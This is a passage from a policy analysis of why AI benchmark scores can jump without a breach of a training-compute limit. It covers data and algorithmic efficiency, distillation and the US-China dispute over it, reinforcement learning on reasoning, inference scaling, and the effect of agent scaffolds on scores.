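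Nanochat, a small open-source language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, allows a rough check on these figures. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts its training cost at $73, for three hours on eight H100 chips. He estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week at $8 per hour each. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses how this reduction splits into four factors, and says he didn't check the split in detail.

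| Cause | Byrnes's guess | Reduces training FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | Yes |
| Tuning for particular hardware | 2.5x | No |
| Better data | 8x | Yes |

Only the gains from algorithms and data count as training efficiency for a compute limit. Together they made training 40x more efficient over seven years, or about 1.7x a year. An observer who used the fall in cost to measure software progress would overstate that progress by a factor of 15.

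The data factor looks plausible, since OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, a selected set of educational pages. But 8x over seven years is only about 1.35x a year, and at that pace a sixfold gain would take six years. The comparison also concerns a run of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and abilities that were impressive in 2019, so we can't infer from it how much expert-written and synthetic data add to a much larger model.

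### How distillation works

In ordinary pre-training, the training program compares the model's prediction with the one token that actually came next. In distillation, the student model instead learns from a teacher's predictions. After "The capital of France is", a teacher might give "Paris" a probability of 90%, "a" 4% and thousands of other tokens the rest. The student's loss for that position is

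L = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Ordinary training uses the same formula with p equal to 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. The teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have been reasonable, so the student can learn more from each token.

This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which in practice usually means having a copy of the model. A developer who can use the teacher only through a website or programming interface can still collect its written answers and train on them as ordinary text. People also call this distillation, and it is the practice in dispute between the United States and China.

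An early example is DistilBERT, a 2019 model distilled from Google's language model BERT. According to the Epoch AI post, it kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. An observer who estimated DistilBERT's compute from its scores would have overestimated it by a factor of about 30. In more recent results, the compute saved depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) covers models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own reasoning model R1. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, distillation saved several times the pre-training compute, while on the competition problems in MATH, the saving was several orders of magnitude.

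Very small students lose much of the benefit. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do worse on tasks unlike the tests their makers had in mind, and OpenAI's "mini" models tend to be weaker at recalling facts. The piece tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably doesn't make up for having ten times less compute. In the running example, a reduction of that size could by itself bring the implied 6 × 10^25 FLOP below 10^25.

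Distillation is a good explanation when a developer catches up with a stronger model, but a poor one when a developer overtakes every model known to exist. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to match the best existing model, but it can't give access to much higher capabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that some student models slightly outperformed their teachers, but that distillation can't beat ordinary training when both have enough data and compute.

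### Counting the teacher's compute

The 3% figure for DistilBERT excludes the compute used to train BERT, its teacher. Including it brings the total to 103% of BERT's own, so there is no saving. Busbridge and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a large set of experiments with students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists or will serve other purposes. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, it is better to use the compute to train the student directly.

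The teacher also uses compute to write the data, though often very little. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. Writing those tokens takes 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 0.003% of the imaginary ceiling. Synthetic data for pre-training takes more. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the ceiling, to write as many tokens as the rephrased part of Nemotron-CC contains. It would use more if the developer discarded many attempts.

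Counting the compute used to generate the data therefore rarely puts a model over an agreement's compute limit, but counting the teacher's training often does. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes distillation as a potential loophole, because compute spent on earlier models can partly replace compute in later ones. It gives the example of MiniMA, a model distilled from Meta's LLaMA2-7B with 50 times less compute. The EU's rules close only part of this loophole because they count the compute that generates synthetic data but not the teacher's own training.

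It makes more sense to ask who trained the teacher, and when, than to add the teacher's full compute to every student's total. If an agreement added it, a developer that trained a tiny model on the outputs of someone else's large one would appear to have done a huge training run, and a teacher with a hundred students would count a hundred times.

### Three possible teachers

A lawful teacher is one that the developer has permission to use. It might be the developer's own earlier model, trained within the limit or before the agreement took effect, or a suitably licensed open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, behind the best closed ones. A developer far behind the frontier could therefore jump most of the way to it by using a lawful teacher, and other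 parties could check this explanation by testing the teacher themselves.

Alternatively, the teacher may be another company's model, used against that company's terms. In a joint advisory from September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 through resellers and shared subscriptions. The agencies call this the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and believe that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

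A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the distillation allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. China's Foreign Ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

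There is good evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, a practice called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples for training an Alibaba model. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

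The evidence on how much distillation contributed is much weaker. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both first appeared months before GPT-5, so GPT-5's outputs could have gone only into later versions. Epoch AI estimates a several-fold saving, which would make distillation important to these companies but not the whole explanation.

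Under a compute limit, an accusation that a company distilled a rival's model would partly help that company. If it did take its capabilities from the rival's model, it needed less training compute than its scores suggest, so the jump is weaker evidence of a secret training run. The company might then have to choose between admitting that it broke the rival's terms and remaining under suspicion of breaking the limit. Its government might prefer that it stay silent. A denial of distillation is therefore not strong evidence that distillation didn't happen. The rival has its own evidence, since it can search its logs for the accounts and requests involved.

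The remaining possibility is that the developer used an undeclared teacher model of its own, and only this one may breach the compute limit. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it in-house and distils it into a declared model trained with 6 × 10^24. An audit of the declared model's training run would find nothing wrong, because that run stayed within the limit. An observer who suspected the declared model of breaking the limit would have correctly suspected the developer but identified the wrong model. Training the teacher would take about 34 million H100 chip-hours, or ten weeks on 20,000 chips. An inspector would have to look for those chip-hours elsewhere in the developer's data centres and ask which model generated the declared model's training data.

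## Reinforcement learning on reasoning and longer thinking in use

Distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it can't easily explain how a developer overtook every known model. Reinforcement learning on reasoning needs no teacher, only problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, scored far above its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems step by step, and it also let the model write far more reasoning before each answer. A limit on training compute covers the training but not the extra reasoning, which happens when people use the finished model.

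### Learning from checked answers

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure for mathematics. At each step, the training program picks 48 problems and has the model write 16 solutions to each, with some randomness so that they differ. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and scores the solution 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong.

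The program then compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so a right solution is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The program changes the parameters to make the tokens in the above-average solutions more probable and those in the others less probable. The slightly better model then attempts the next 48 problems. The longest run repeated this for 7,400 steps, with larger batches of problems.

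The model learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves, because every attempt then gets the average score. Developers therefore need many problems of the right difficulty, but nobody has to write out the solutions. A list of final answers is enough for mathematics, and a set of tests that the code must pass is enough for programming. Attempts in which the model checks its work or gives up on a bad approach tend to succeed more often, so training reinforces these habits and the reasoning gets longer.

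Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question with small models trained on chess games and then on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never played, though it also strengthened wrong ones. It steadily raised the share of puzzles the models solved in one attempt. Except in the smallest model, it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts.

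### Thinking longer and trying many times

A developer can also raise the scores of a finished model by using more inference compute. The simplest way is to let it write a longer chain of reasoning. Another is to have it attempt the same problem many times and pick one of the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

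1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success, the chance that all k = 50 attempts fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is 92%. Fourteen attempts are enough for an even chance. If reinforcement learning raises p to 50%, the model has that chance with a single attempt, so a score based on one attempt can rise sharply even if the old model could already find the answer occasionally.

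If a model has a 5% chance of being right on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one right answer in 50 attempts, but this is only useful with a reliable checker. On average, the 50 attempts contain 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones, so picking one at random is still right only 5% of the time. A checker that accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones would accept about 2.5 right answers and 4.75 wrong ones. An accepted answer would then be right about a third of the time, and making 500 attempts instead of 50 wouldn't improve that. Picking the most common answer works without a checker, but only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

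The formula also assumes that every problem has the same p. If a model averages 5% on a test because it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, 50 attempts would still leave its score at 5%.

Extra inference compute helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord adds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that it tends to help with tasks that take people a long time, since these leave more room for useful thinking.

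### What the first reasoning models gained

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much extra pre-training would have produced the same gains. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark score, using OpenAI models whose compute they could estimate. They then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's compute. On the science questions of GPQA, this gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 9x. The researchers think o1 most likely took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o.

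These figures nearly reproduce the running example. If a developer gives its declared model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP the same treatment, the new model takes at most 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. On the old curve, its GPQA score corresponds to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the hypothetical ceiling of 10^25.

The researchers found similar gains for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet over the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with estimates from 1x to 100x and a central value of around 10x. Users can turn off Claude 3.7's extended thinking, so the researchers could test the model with and without it. Reasoning training and longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally, which for a total of 10x means a factor of about 3.2 each. On the invented scale, an observer who gave the old and new models equal time to think would then see a rise of 5 points instead of 10.

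The even split probably overstates the effect of training. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so part of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argues that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. He accepts that training made the longer reasoning productive, so a developer couldn't have got the same result by telling the old model to write more.

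Epoch AI lists several other weaknesses in its estimates:

- The pairs of models are partly guesses. Claude 3.7 may be more than Claude 3.5 with reasoning training, and OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.
- The curves rest on few models, and some of the test questions may have been in the training data.
- The method ignores other improvements in algorithms over the same period, which may have led the researchers to underestimate the gain from reasoning.
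- The gains differ widely between benchmarks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7's gain was four times as large on a mock mathematics olympiad test as on GPQA, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed almost no improvement from reasoning.

I'd trust the order of magnitude for mathematics and science questions, but not the 9x itself.

The effect was large enough to show up in the industry-wide trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that models can complete half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, that length grew about 3.3x a year on the older trend and about 10x a year for models released in 2024 and 2025. The post attributes the change largely to reinforcement learning and notes that companies' compute costs didn't grow faster than before. An observer who extrapolated the older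 trend could have suspected several developers at once of secret training runs.

But a developer can only introduce reasoning training once. It is now standard, so the two models compared in a dispute today almost certainly both have it. Reasoning can then explain a new jump only if the developer improved its reinforcement learning, used more of it or let the model think for longer.

### A better model from a smaller run

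GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows that developers can also use these methods to reduce training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In one illustration, a model cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match its performance. The tenfold saving in pre-training is rough and varies with the benchmark.

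OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive, and competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something. OpenAI was also short of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have continued the pattern of earlier GPT models, would have needed at least 200,000 of them.

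The saving applies only to the final run. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it ran more experiments. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projected spending. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that other companies also seem to use most of this compute outside the final run.

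GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but an outside observer could easily have inferred a larger one, because OpenAI's computing grew and its model improved. GPT-5 would have been easier to defend than GPT-4.5 under a limit on each model's training compute, but OpenAI might have had more to explain under a cap on research compute.

### When reinforcement learning becomes a large training run

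Reinforcement learning gave developers gains for little compute because they had previously used almost none for it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training out of a total of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. For R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pre-training compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart from the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that xAI had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

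Ord works out what each tenfold increase costs. The table applies his arithmetic to a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute (FLOP) | Growth in total from the last tenfold increase | Within a ceiling of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1 × 10^24 | – | Yes |
| 10% | 6.6 × 10^24 | 1.09x | Yes |
| 100% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.8x | No |
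| 1,000% | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5.5x | No |

Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds only 9% to the total, so an innocent developer can do it without coming near the limit. If reinforcement learning equals pre-training, it uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the two together exceed the limit. A developer who says "we only did more reinforcement learning" is then admitting a breach, unless the agreement covers only pre-training.

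An agreement can also limit reinforcement learning separately. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) summarises a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and Barnett to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. A developer could then use at most a tenth of the main limit for reinforcement learning.

Either kind of limit needs a rule for counting compute, and a rule that counted only updates to the model would miss much of it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the work into sampling solutions, updating the model and scoring. Sampling takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and updating takes about 6 more if the program trains on that solution. Sampling is therefore at least a quarter of the two combined, and more if the program discards many solutions. Scoring adds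 little if it only runs software tests, but it can add a lot if another large model is the judge.

Chip-hours can also mislead an inspector, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning takes about 9 million H100 chip-hours, twice as many as the same amount of pre-training. An inspector who applied the pre-training rate would count those chip-hours as 8 × 10^24 FLOP. With the 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, the total would come to 1.4 × 10^25, even though the developer had stopped exactly at the ceiling.

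### How far reinforcement learning can raise scores

In the example, the ceiling leaves 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. A developer that used 6 × 10^22 FLOP for reinforcement learning on its last model could therefore use 67 times as much and still comply. Whether this would explain a 10-point jump depends on how well reinforcement learning scales, and there is little evidence on that.

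Ord starts from two graphs OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times as much inference compute raises the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later graph for o3 fits this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times as much inference has about the same effect as 100 times as much pre-training. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

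By this rule, increasing reinforcement learning compute by some factor helps about as much as increasing pre-training compute by the cube root of that factor. A 67-fold increase is then equivalent to about 4 times as much pre-training, which adds 6 points on the invented scale, and something else has to account for the remaining 4 points.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much one can conclude from these graphs. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there are few data points, and the company had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning needed so little of it. Better methods can also make the line steeper. The piece notes that Khatri and colleagues' recipe improves more than twice as fast as an older standard method, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's. If a developer's new methods doubled the slope,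 the same 67-fold increase would match the effect of about 16 times as much pre-training, more than enough to explain the whole jump.

Khatri and colleagues provide the most systematic measurements, from over 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They describe the share of problems a model solves, R, as an S-shaped function of the reinforcement learning compute, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

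R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000, which followed the prediction closely.

With B = 2, about the value they found for their recipe, increasing compute ninefold can take a model from 10% of the possible gain to 90%. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 9% of pre-training compute, total training compute rises by only 8%, yet scores on similar problems could rise sharply. The model then has little left to gain, and more compute won't take it past A unless the developer changes the method, the problems or the underlying model.

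Some of the changes that raise the ceiling, A, are very small. The software that generates solutions and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities because of rounding, which disturbs the training. In one experiment, doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised A from 52% to 61%. The fix mattered much less when combined with the researchers' other improvements, but it shows that a developer can get a sudden gain from a few lines of code. Pre-training also matters, since a larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the researchers' 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

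These results don't directly contradict Ord's, because Khatri and colleagues mainly measured progress on problems of the kind they trained on, while Ord looked at competition scores across much larger runs. There is also a good theoretical reason to expect poor returns on long tasks. A model learns something from every token in pre-training, but a task that takes a million tokens and ends in a pass or a fail gives the model at most one bit of information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning on such tasks yields roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

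Two studies from 2026 suggest how a developer would divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* finds that pre-training should get the largest share, and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Both studies use far smaller or simpler models than those in a real dispute. Still, a developer that had been spending 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning could plausibly get a better model by moving some compute there from pre-training, without changing its declared training compute.

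How large such a gain looks, and whether it appears at all, can depend on how long the tester lets the model think. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and cut off its reasoning at about 8,000 tokens. At that length, its accuracy on AIME rose by 41 percentage points. With 64,000 tokens allowed, it scored 22 points lower than the original model, because it had learnt to stop early. Training on easier problems, which it could finish in time, avoided this.

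The stage when this growth took little compute may now be over. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that developers couldn't keep increasing post-training compute at the existing pace for much more than a year, because it would soon make up a large part of the whole budget. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, still described the leading companies as intensely focused on scaling up reinforcement learning. If both are right, further gains now require a substantial amount of training compute, and under a compute ceiling developers would have to take it from pre-training.

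### The exchange rate between training and thinking

A developer that has no training compute left can still use more inference compute. Ord cites research in which ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. As a rule of thumb, he counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. If the developer multiplies inference by m, the model performs like one with

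C × m^0.7

In the running example, the new scores imply ten times the old model's training compute. To reach those scores through longer thinking alone, the model must think m times as long, where m^0.7 = 10, so m is about 27. Training compute stays at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so there is no breach.

Ord gives a more extreme example in which 10,000 times as much inference lifts a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the level of one trained with 10^27. He thinks this could break the approach of governing AI through training compute. But he notes that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help.

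Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument in August 2026 with public benchmark results, and the exchange rate between training and inference held up fairly well. To score 70% on GPQA, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the test, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He reports that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), close to the 27 times given by Ord's rule, although his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

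The more extreme example did less well. Scores levelled off in every period Ruiloba Portilla looked at, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget. He concludes that training compute still limits what longer thinking can achieve. His data are sparse, though, and the training compute for most closed models is an estimate. He also didn't study repeated attempts with a checker, where the formula above suggests large gains are possible. Models have generally become able to make good use of more tokens over time, so the plateau for one generation may not apply to the next.

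Reinforcement learning seems to help raise the plateau. In the discussion of *How well does RL scale?*, one reader objected that GPT-5 with a lot of inference is far better than GPT-4 with a lot of inference, and that no amount of extra thinking would close the gap. Ord agreed, and said he thought most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from this. An observer might therefore give the developer's old model 27 times as many tokens, see little improvement and wrongly conclude that longer thinking can't explain the new model's scores.

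Longer thinking also doesn't explain every capability jump in which a new model writes more. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. If a model uses ten times as many tokens to finish a task that would take a person ten times as long, it is working about as efficiently as before. Only an increase in tokens for tasks of the same size counts as longer thinking here. According to the newsletter, most progress in 2025 probably did not come from longer thinking in this sense.

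### A fixed model and many chips

Raising a test score in this way takes very little hardware. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so writing 1.6 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. At a tenth of peak speed, that is less than one H100 chip-hour. Any developer able to train a model near the ceiling could use thousands of times as much compute on a test, and a limit on training compute would not prevent it.

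A developer needs a large stock of chips to use the model at the higher level all the time. If each task takes 27 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only one twenty-seventh as many tasks. A secretly trained larger model would be much less limited in this way. Two developers whose models have identical scores can therefore differ greatly in how much work those models could do for an economy or an army.

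The extra cost shrinks as inference gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the total cost had fallen by a factor of three even though each token was more expensive. If costs keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a 27-fold increase in cost disappears within about one and a half to two years.

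A developer with many chips can therefore comply with the limit and still gain much of the capability it was meant to prevent, at least on important tasks with checkable answers. Ord considers adding a lower training threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference, but he points out that this would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut. Counting inference directly would be harder still, because whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on how someone used it.

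Extra inference can also produce a lasting improvement in the model. A developer can have its model think at great length, keep the best results, train the model to produce them directly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind used such a loop in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, which learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. The program searched many moves ahead, and DeepMind trained its neural network to predict what the search would choose. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. By the end of training, the network played at the level of a human professional even without search.

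Ord is unsure whether the same loop would take language models very far, since it might soon reach a plateau or work only where answers are easy to check. If it does work, the new model scores higher than the old one even when both can use the same number of thinking tokens. An observer who equalised thinking time would still see a jump, and the developer would have recorded the compute behind it as sampling. The European Commission's guidelines count that sampling as training compute, so the developer could use this explanation only while the sampling compute stayed under the ceiling.

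## Higher scores from the same model: scaffolds, elicitation and the tests themselves

The causes covered so far change the model or give it longer to think. A developer's scores can also rise without new training when someone connects the model to better software, finds out how to get more from it, or changes the test. Each of these changes undermines the suspicious observer's second premise, that the scores reflect training and that both models took the tests on equal terms.

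### One game with two scaffolds

A language model only produces text. To work as an agent, it needs another program to send it the task, carry out the actions it names, return the results and decide when to stop. This program is called a scaffold or harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) defines scaffolds as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model solve agentic tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, shows how much a scaffold can matter. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model a text version of the screen, the model reasons and names an action, and the scaffold carries it out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. If the model worked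 out on move 12 that a switch opens a door, then on move 13 it could see that it had pressed the switch, along with any short note it had written, but not the reasoning behind the move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI's own scaffold kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, it finished all six levels.

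OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect with a newer model. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives Astra's score as 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning, both at the highest effort setting. The better result also cost a third less. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the standard scaffold, so most of the improvement between the two models was real. But an observer who compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 98.6% would credit the new model with 36 points that came from the scaffold.

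### How much scaffolds add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic estimates of such gains. It reviewed techniques applied after a model's initial training and converted each benefit into a compute-equivalent gain. One example was Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as its pre-training. On the invented scale used above, a 20-fold gain is worth 13 points. A more elaborate agent scaffold gave at least a tenfold gain on a programming test, but each answer took about 80 times as much inference compute.

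Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. The gains also apply only to certain tests, since a calculator doesn't help a model write essays. As with reasoning training, the old and new models in a dispute today probably both already have the main abilities, such as using tools.

Recent comparisons keep a current model fixed and change only the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require searching the web and reading files. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used CORE-Bench v1.1, where an agent must rerun the code behind published research. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected results from other sources, including some on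 SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a corrected version of those tasks. *SWE-Serve* (2026) covers engineering work on the software that runs AI models.

| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | CORE-Bench v1.1 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 44 | Nadgir and colleagues |
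| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, harder level | – | – | 28 | Starace |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | 9.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 69.8% | 75.5% | 5.7 | *SWE-Serve* |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | Dan and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues argue from results like the third row that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model. With one standard scaffold, the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro scored within 4.9 points of each other, about half the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's scores on two different scaffolds. Dan and colleagues find nearly the opposite. In their experiment, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run solved its task, and the choice of model 2.7%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance.

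Part of this disagreement is a ceiling effect, since a model that solves 96% of the tasks with its worst scaffold has little room to improve. Inkling, the weakest of the three models that Dan and colleagues compared, solved between 21 and 32 of the 51 hardest tasks, depending on the scaffold. The scaffold's effect also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently the same models rank across different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. It reports 0.85 for one version of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 for a web-browsing test, though both estimates are imprecise.

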